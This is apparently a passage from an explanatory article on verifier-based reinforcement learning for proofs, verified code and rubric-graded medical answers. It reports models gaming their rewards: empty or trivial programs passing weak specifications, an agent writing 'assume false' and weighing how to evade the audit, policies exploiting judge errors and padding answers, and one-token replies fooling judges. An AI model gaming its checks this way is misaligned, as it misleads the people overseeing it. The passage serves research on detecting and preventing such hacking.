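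Three remedies worked. One was to prevent the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes. Another was to use a wider range of situations in the safety training. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that permission breaks this link.

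The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating would work, so the study shows that such a spread can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in normal training. The study also concerns deliberate tampering, whereas the wrong programs that passed Zhang's tests had ordinary bugs. Nobody has shown that rewarding programs with such bugs makes a model misbehave elsewhere.

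## Machine-checked proofs in Lean and Dafny

A proof can cover every possible input. For the web shop's page count, a specification could require that the pages have room for all the products and that one page fewer would not:

(pages − 1) × per_page < items ≤ pages × per_page

For any positive page size, only the correct count meets both conditions. A program verifier would therefore reject the patch that rounded to the nearest whole number, even if no one thought to test it with 23 products.

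Machine-checked proof is the strictest kind of check that developers use in RLVR. Faulty proofs very rarely pass, so most of the remaining risk is that the specification may not match what its author meant.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The user builds a proof with tactics, short commands that change the goal, which is what remains to be proved. For example, to prove "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true", one tactic takes "P and Q" as a hypothesis. A second splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P. The hypothesis proves each of them, which completes the proof.

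Some tactics are complicated programs that could contain bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. The tactics produce a proof term, which is a full record of the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. A final-answer check would reward the flawed sum of primes that still came to 77, but the kernel would reject the false step.

Lean's kernel can check a proof without a reference answer or model solution, so any statement written in Lean can become a training task. But it is hard to get enough statements, because people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language.

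### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof dealt with this shortage by translating problems into Lean automatically. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a Gemini model to write Lean statements, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. To find more good examples, the team had AlphaProof try to prove that new translations were equivalent to an expert's version, and kept those it could prove. The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million statements, with many versions of each problem.

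Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct in a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 81.3% correct in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics. Wrong translations could still be useful for training, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, if a translation turns "every positive integer" into "every natural number", the claim may fail at zero, and AlphaProof can still train on finding that counterexample.

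AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goals as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many more the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising branches. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into independent parts, only the longest part counts, so a proof with parts of three and five tactics scores −5.

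AlphaProof then trains the network to imitate the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, and discards failed attempts. This is closer to training on filtered answers than to GRPO, although AlphaProof keeps generating new attempts with the current network. It also prioritizes statements it has solved in some but not all recent attempts, much as GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

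After the search, a separate run of Lean checks the complete file and confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a solver that could add its own could "prove" any theorem by declaring it an axiom.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems by hand, so the result didn't depend on the automatic translator. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

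Each solution took two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. In the main training, translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips) and reinforcement learning took another 80,000.

Newer systems have overtaken AlphaProof, whose best score was 56.1% on a held-out part of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university competition. By 30 September 2026, according to the leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026), Aleph Prover and four other systems had solved all 672 problems in the benchmark's Lean track.

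Some recent provers need no special training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) uses general language models in a loop that plans a proof, checks the plan, writes the Lean code and revises the plan if necessary. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, but only 10 of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Such a system still needs Lean to determine which attempts are valid proofs.

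### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, ICML 2026) looks for mismatches and other defects in five widely used Lean benchmarks.

Some defects come from Lean's arithmetic, which gives every expression a value. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives 0. The claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for Lean's natural numbers, for example when a = 2 and b = 3. No correct proof of the claim exists, so the kernel will never accept one.

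Contradictory assumptions have the opposite effect, because anything follows from them. An earlier statement in the benchmark CombiBench assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. But zero is smaller than N, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so a prover could derive the conclusion from the contradiction without doing any of the intended mathematics.

The automated checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain 10,318 statements in total. The number of findings can overstate the number of wrong statements, because the same problem can appear in several versions, one statement can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. A language model that reviewed the warnings for one benchmark removed 35% of them without losing any confirmed defect. The most reliable count is the 398 findings for which the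 checks proved the defect mechanically, for instance with a counterexample. Of these, 208 were in ProverBench.

Defects in formal statements can lower or raise provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements with proven defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than the original problems inflate scores. When other researchers repaired such statements in the benchmark ProofNet, provers' success rates fell. Similarly, the AI system Aristotle found an easy proof of a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, an open research question, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended.

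A language model can also extend formal proof to ordinary mathematics questions by translating each answer into a formal statement for a prover to check. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for one such pipeline, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Simple rule-based checkers reached a precision of at least 99% on mathematics. The tests used different data, but the gap suggests that unreliable translation can cancel out the advantage of a strict proof check.

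The software around the kernel can have bugs. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in one tactic let an unfinished proof pass without the usual warning. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Lean's developers fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker that limits the axioms and tactics a proof may use.

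Even a valid proof of a faithful statement can be irrelevant to the larger goal. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes an agent that contributed 21 kernel-checked theorems to a larger proof project. None of them was a step toward the project's main goal, which remained unproved.

### How Dafny checks a program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A specification in Dafny consists mainly of preconditions, which must hold when a function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. Dafny derives proof obligations from the code and its specification. These are logical conditions that together imply that the program is correct. Dafny passes them to a solver, a program that tries to prove them automatically. The solver can fail to prove a true condition or run out of time, so Dafny rejects some correct programs.

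Loops usually need extra help. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function that searches a list for a value x. It returns the first position where x occurs, or the length of the list if x is absent. The solver can't run the loop on every possible list, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that none of the positions checked so far contains x. Three of the obligations are then:

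- The invariant holds at the start, when the function hasn't checked any positions.
- Another pass through the loop preserves it, because the function either finds x and returns or moves on.
- If the loop reaches the end of the list, the invariant implies that x is absent.

Together these cover lists of any length. Language models tend to be better at writing the code than at finding such invariants, so many attempts fail verification even though the program is correct.

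### A sorting routine that returns an empty list

Suppose a task asks for a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the specification has a single postcondition:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

If a Dafny specification only compares pairs of positions in the returned list, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because there are no pairs to compare. Dafny would accept this routine, and a policy could earn full reward with it.

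Obvious repairs still leave gaps. If the input is 3, 1, 3, these sorted outputs would pass:

| Condition added to "the output is sorted" | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| None | an empty list |
| It has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It has the same length and uses only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It contains each number as many times as the input does | 1, 3, 3 |

In Dafny the programmer can write the last condition, the one that was missing, as `multiset(output) == multiset(input)`, where a multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repetitions. An ordinary set would ignore the second 3, so 1, 3 would also pass. With the multiset condition, every input has exactly one acceptable output, so any routine that Dafny verifies must sort correctly.

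Weak specifications do more harm here than mistranslated statements did in AlphaProof's training. A proof of a mistranslated theorem is still a valid proof, and the policy can learn useful reasoning from it. But if a weak specification rewards the policy for a program that just returns an empty list, training makes that useless program more likely.

### Tan's 199,662 Dafny calls

For a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming tasks translated into Dafny. The first training run used GRPO with eight rollouts per task and made an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise.

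The reward also guarded against tampering. It gave 0 if the policy had changed the original preconditions or postconditions. It also rejected the command `assume false`, which tells Dafny to accept a contradiction as true, and another command that switches verification off.

The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because a program that only compiled earned 0.1, the peak means Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs. By the end of training, the held-out average had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on training tasks had reached 0.752.

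Tan then read the policy's programs for five held-out tasks and found that some of the reward came from degenerate solutions. In "Cowbell Packing", the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, so the policy returned 0. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the required answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the policy called it and returned the result.

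The guard couldn't catch either solution, because the policy had left the specifications unchanged. Returning 0 is a false positive, while the farm program gives the right answer but offers little practice in programming. With only five tasks examined, it is unclear how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

Tan then filtered the data by having Claude Opus 4.5 score 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. About half (1,149) passed. A new run on these harder tasks reached an average held-out reward of only 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The filter removed many easy rewards but also left the policy with fewer successes to learn from.

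The last experiment used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had up to four attempts per task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. Success on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth earned 0.42. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier now carried a penalty of 0.5 points.

The thesis reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these figures aren't comparable. The first is the smaller model's average reward, including partial credit, and the second is the share of tasks that the larger model verified within four attempts. The larger model verified 5.4% before training, so it did improve a great deal. But it rarely repaired its mistakes. Of 90 verified solutions in the logs from held-out tasks, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. After a failed attempt, the model often submitted an almost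 empty program.

### Partial credit and a separate audit

Ma and colleagues designed a reward that distinguishes between failed attempts. They trained agents with Dafny and with Nagini, a verifier for Python, and kept Verus, a verifier for Rust, for testing. The agents had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its messages and revise their work. In some tasks the agents wrote both the code and the proof annotations, such as loop invariants, while in others they were given correct code and had to add only the annotations.

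Before each task begins, the system counts the proof obligations in every category. The agent's score is a weighted average of the share it proves in each. In code-writing tasks, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety conditions, such as staying within the bounds of a list, a weight of 0.5. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and the agent proves one of the former and three of the latter:

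score = (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/4) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.58

Fixing the counts in advance prevents the agent from collecting points for easy obligations it adds itself, such as the invariant "true". A fully verified program earns a bonus of 2 points, for a total of up to 3.

A separate audit can override the verifier's result. It compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof. A submission loses 1 point and the bonus for changing the specification, and 3 points for an unproved assumption. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, which is always worse than an honest partial attempt but better than assuming the conclusion.

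These are the results for code writing with the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as percentages of held-out tasks verified:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, programs written by people | 66.1 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Proof, Python models of real software repairs | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| HumanEval-Verus, a language and verifier not used in training | 17.2 | 36.6 |

The researchers chose the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out tasks, so the first two results are probably slightly inflated. The comparison with a simpler reward is more informative. An otherwise matching run that gave 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else reached 71.0% on DafnyBench. Partial credit therefore made a large difference, probably because it provides a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. When the agents had to write only the annotations, the two rewards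 gave similar results (76.7% and 75.2%).

Part of the success on code-writing tasks came from a second model, trained only to write annotations, which tried to complete the proofs in the agent's submissions. Without this second model, the DafnyBench score was 88.7%.

One DafnyBench task showed why the audit was necessary. It required a whole number whose square lay strictly between x and y whenever y exceeded x by more than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, because the next square after 4 is 9. The agent noticed the problem and wrote `assume false`, and Dafny reported success. The program would have received the full 3 points on verification alone, but the audit reduced its score to −3. In its next turn, the agent considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

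Such attempts became rare. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model, and for the largest model the rate fell to nearly zero.

The audit protects the specification from changes, but it doesn't check whether the specification was strong enough. If a task required only a sorted list, an agent that returned an empty one would pass the audit and earn all 3 points. Ma and colleagues took their specifications from existing benchmarks and had no filter like Tan's for trivial ones. The 100% on SWE-Proof therefore shows that the programs met their specifications, which may require less than users would want.

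In a further experiment, the agent had to submit a patch to the real software along with a Python model for verification, and the project's hidden tests provided an independent check of the patch. The share of patches that passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% during training. At the final evaluation, 87.2% of the Python models passed verification, so in at least 14.7% of tasks the agent had a valid proof but a patch that failed the tests. The proof covered only the model of the required behaviour, and nothing guaranteed that the patch behaved the same way.

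## Medical and scientific answers graded against rubrics

Nobody knows how to write a formal specification of good medical advice, so a proof checker cannot grade it. A program also cannot run the advice like code or compare it with a short reference answer. Two sound answers to a question about treatment may have hardly a sentence in common, and an answer that reads well may recommend a dangerous dose. Developers who train models on such questions instead use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with a separate rubric for each question. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets.

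Marking one criterion at a time is easier for the judge than grading the whole answer, because each criterion covers one thing. But the reward now depends on judgement both in choosing the criteria and in marking answers against them, and either step can go wrong.

### One medical question, four criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini wrote the science criteria, both working from a reference answer supplied with each question. A rubric has 7.5 criteria on average. Each criterion's label sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

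One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The reference answer multiplies the patient's base deficit (a measure of the missing alkali) by the weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause harm.

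Suppose answer A works out the 780 mEq, notes how severe the acidosis is and recommends the whole amount. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why a partial dose is safer, but shows no calculation. Four of the seven criteria would apply like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
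| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Answer A gets 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 and answer B gets 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57. Training would favour B, but only by a small margin, even though A recommends five times the dose. In a weighted sum, a dangerous recommendation lowers the reward no more than a missing fact of the same weight does.

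If a rubric has a single criterion, such as "the answer is 77", the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward of 1 or 0. With several criteria, answers can earn partial credit, as incomplete Dafny proofs did.

The rubric for this question also includes a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks". According to the paper, pitfalls describe good behaviour, so meeting one adds to the reward. A judge that took this one literally would therefore credit answers that leave out the warning. The published rubric gives it a weight of −1, which would penalize answers that meet it, but the training formula replaced such numbers with the fixed weights, and +0.9 would reward the omission.

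Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the sum, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, but it doesn't record which criteria contributed to the reward.

### What the rubrics added

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. For the test, Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others, with these scores in per cent:

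| What the judge had when it gave its mark | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written without reference answers did no better than having the judge compare responses directly with a reference answer. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than that direct comparison, but the difference is 0.3 points. Another table in the paper gives 37.2 for what appears to be the same reference-based method, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The model's rubrics were therefore about as useful as the physicians',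 and far cheaper.

The finer details of the rubrics made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

A larger doubt is that GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in the paper's main HealthBench comparison. A policy could do well there by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly, without giving better advice. The multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond avoids most of this problem. On that test, the rubrics' relative advantage over unguided marks was at most 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

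### Credit that better judges refuse

A later study from the same company, Scale AI, examined this doubt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers, but its marks were not used in training. Because the judge and the panel marked the same answers against the same rubrics, any disagreement between them came from the marking.

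On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. As training continued, the policy's new credit from the weaker judge evidently came less from better answers and more from exploiting the judge's errors. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise.

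These are shares of new credits, which are more likely than old ones to be mistakes. A judge that marks a borderline criterion differently on two occasions can give a new credit even though the answer is no better. The rise is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the starting level. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and ended at 31.6%.

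Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 wrong credits into three groups of similar size. The bicarbonate question can illustrate each:

- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion. One criterion asks for the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values, and an answer that gives only the weight gets the credit.
- The judge fills in something that the answer leaves unstated. The answer recommends a low dose, and the judge assumes the reason for it.
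- The judge matches the topic instead of the claim. The answer discusses safe dosing in general and gets credit for recommending 150 mEq.

GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

Some of a judge's bias cancels out during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus random noise and bias, such as a preference for long answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a bias that is the same for every answer only shifts the scores by a constant. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean. A preference for length doesn't cancel, so the policy can learn to exploit it.

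The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' marks with those of medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, so some of the credits that only the panel rejected may have been deserved. Three judges also provide fewer than three independent opinions. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

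The study also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

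In the same measurements, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 out of 1 when it could see the rubric, more than any trained version scored without seeing it. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to guess which criteria a rubric would contain, and relatively little of the training may have taught it medicine.

### Higher marks for worse answers

Perfect marking would not help if the rubric left out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after the medical training that used the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not.

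On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. They were also 2.8 times as long.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. An answer could meet all four bicarbonate criteria and then recommend a drug the patient must not take, without losing any reward. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

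However, the instructions for the comparison without rubrics favoured the starting model. Judges were told to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes, which amounts to a small rubric. The loss of conciseness may partly reflect those instructions, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to attribute to them. No clinicians compared the answers, and each training run used a single random seed.

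HealthBench scores rose during this same run. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench also mostly concern content (76.1% of the weight), so the benchmark may reward the same padding. This weakens the case for the 35.9% that Gunjal and colleagues reported, even if every answer was graded correctly.

One response is to keep editing the rubric during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria when the policy's mistakes expose a gap, while keeping the original requirements. This approach can only repair faults that a person or a model notices.

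### Approval for a colon

A judge with an easier task than rubric grading can fail more badly. In some RLVR systems, a model replaces the rule that compares a final answer with the reference. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and outputs yes or no.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept approving them.

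The researchers then tried ten contentless replies, including a blank space and a colon, on questions from five datasets. These are the percentages that each judge approved:

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of reply and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
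| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

These judges are old by now, but the pattern is still instructive. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, so size was no protection. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was no protection either, and on grade-school problems it raised the smaller Qwen model's error rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

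Hiding the question from the judge worked much better for mathematics. On the same problems, the larger model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that can see the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference and does not check the response. On broader reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers agree, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

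To retrain the judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers from an earlier project. They added 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence, usually a remark about what the solution would do, and labelled them all as wrong. The last two rows of the table show that training on the graded answers alone removed most of the false acceptances, and adding the truncated answers removed most of the rest. The new judge was no harsher on real answers. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.91 without the truncated answers.

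The defence covers only one family of tricks. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for short replies that a policy could plausibly write, and found sets of them that fooled judges more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. A rubric gives some protection, because a reply such as a colon contains no dose, formula or explanation for the judge to credit, but the rubric judges in the previous experiments made subtler mistakes.

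### Checklists and reward models

Rubrics seem to work better than the usual alternative for open-ended tasks, a reward model fitted to human preferences. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, turned 130,000 user instructions into checklists. For each instruction, a large Qwen model was given several answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The same model then scored new answers on every item. A small program also scored the exact items, such as whether a text contains a certain word.

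The scores didn't serve as rewards in online training. For each instruction the policy wrote two answers, the checklist determined the better one, and the policy learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization. The researchers repeated the procedure with other ways of choosing the better answer, which makes the comparison fairly clean:

| What chose the better answer | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
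|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two measure general chat quality. Only the checklist improved results on every test, including a fifth, IFEval. But the title overstates the checklist's advantage, because Skywork was better at general chat, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, and both reward models predicted recorded preferences more accurately than the checklist did, especially about safety. The strongest result is the difference between the last two rows, because they used the same judge and only the checklist changed.

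In early runs, the policy still exploited a gap in the checklists by sometimes writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added an item to every checklist requiring a direct response in a suitable tone, without irrelevant material. Criteria of this kind had little weight in the medical rubrics. The method also needs a lot of computation, since grading the pairs took about four days on eight high-end processors.

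Rubrics can help even where a program can check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

Rubric rewards are "verifiable" only in a loose sense, because they depend on a model's judgment. A developer can see which criteria an answer received credit for and dispute a particular mark, which isn't possible with a reward model's single score. If the judge gives only one overall mark, however, the developer doesn't get this breakdown.

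### Keywords from a reference text

Some researchers have tried to remove the judge from training. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o-mini divides a reference text into key points and picks out short keywords for each. It also writes small Python functions that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary code computes the whole reward, which is the average of a content score and a style score.

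For each key point, the content score depends on the longest run of keywords that the answer and the reference have in the same order, though other words may come between them:

content score = length of the longest shared sequence / number of keywords in whichever text has more

Suppose the reference has "base deficit", "780 mEq", "partial correction" and "150 mEq", in that order. An answer with only the last two scores 2/4 = 0.5. An answer that lists all four three times has twelve keywords, so it scores 4/12 = 0.33. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of keywords present, with no penalty for repetition, the policy padded its answers and averaged 17.8 on five open-ended tests, compared with 31.1 under the original score.

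The same 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.8 when trained with a reward model and 28.3 when trained with a GPT-4o-mini judge using rubrics. Training it to imitate ten times as many reference texts came close to RLVRR, at 30.5. RLVRR added less than 1% to the training time, and preparing its data cost $21.36. All these tests used general instructions, so they don't show how well RLVRR would work in medicine.

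RLVRR can give a perfect content score to an answer that recommends the opposite of the reference text. For example, "the base deficit calls for 780 mEq, so ignore advice about partial correction with 150 mEq" has all four keywords in order. RLVRR's check is exact and repeatable, so in that respect it is more verifiable than a rubric, but it measures only how closely an answer resembles the reference.

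### The probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that rewards the policy without checking its answer. The policy writes its reasoning for a question, and the system then appends the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy would have written that answer after its reasoning.

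If only one string of characters counts as correct, the method has the same objective as ordinary RLVR. Let z be the reasoning and y* the reference answer. An exact-match verifier gives 1 when the policy's answer is y* and 0 otherwise, so its average reward after z is:

1 × π(y* | x, z) + 0 × (1 − π(y* | x, z)) = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose that after reasoning about a sum of primes, the policy has a 90% chance of giving the correct answer, 77. A verifier would return 1 for 90% of its answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.9 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can only reduce the random variation in the training signal. VeriFree also has no judge that the policy could learn to exploit, and the policy doesn't see the reference answer while it reasons.

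The equivalence fails when a correct answer can be written in more than one form. If the policy would write "1/2" with probability 0.60 and "0.5" with probability 0.35, and the reference is "0.5", the reward is 0.35 although the policy is right 95% of the time. This is a milder form of the false negatives that string comparison produces. In a test on mathematics problems, supplying several equivalent reference answers helped slightly.

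Long answers are a worse problem because the probability of the whole text shrinks with each token. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token reference answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens, which excludes almost any useful medical advice.

Within that limit, VeriFree works about as well as a small model trained to compare answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the model verifier, while the smallest policy scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. On the health questions, all three sizes of policy scored higher with the model verifier, by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

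VeriFree is as verifiable as an exact comparison with the answer key when the answer is short and has one accepted spelling, because the two methods give the same average reward. But for a paragraph of advice, the reward measures only how likely the policy was to write the reference paragraph, so a better paragraph would receive no extra reward.

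## An experiment with deliberately faulty verifiers

Most of the verifiers described so far make mistakes, but the effect of those mistakes on training is hard to measure without a second verifier that makes none. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding errors to a perfect arithmetic checker. The results depended little on how often the checker erred. When it rejected every correct answer written in English, training only slowed down. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the same model trained with the perfect checker.

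### A perfect checker with known faults

The tasks came from Reasoning Gym and involved adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the true answer, 79.637, so the researchers scored every rollout twice. The faulty verifier set the reward used in training, and the perfect one recorded the true reward without influencing training.

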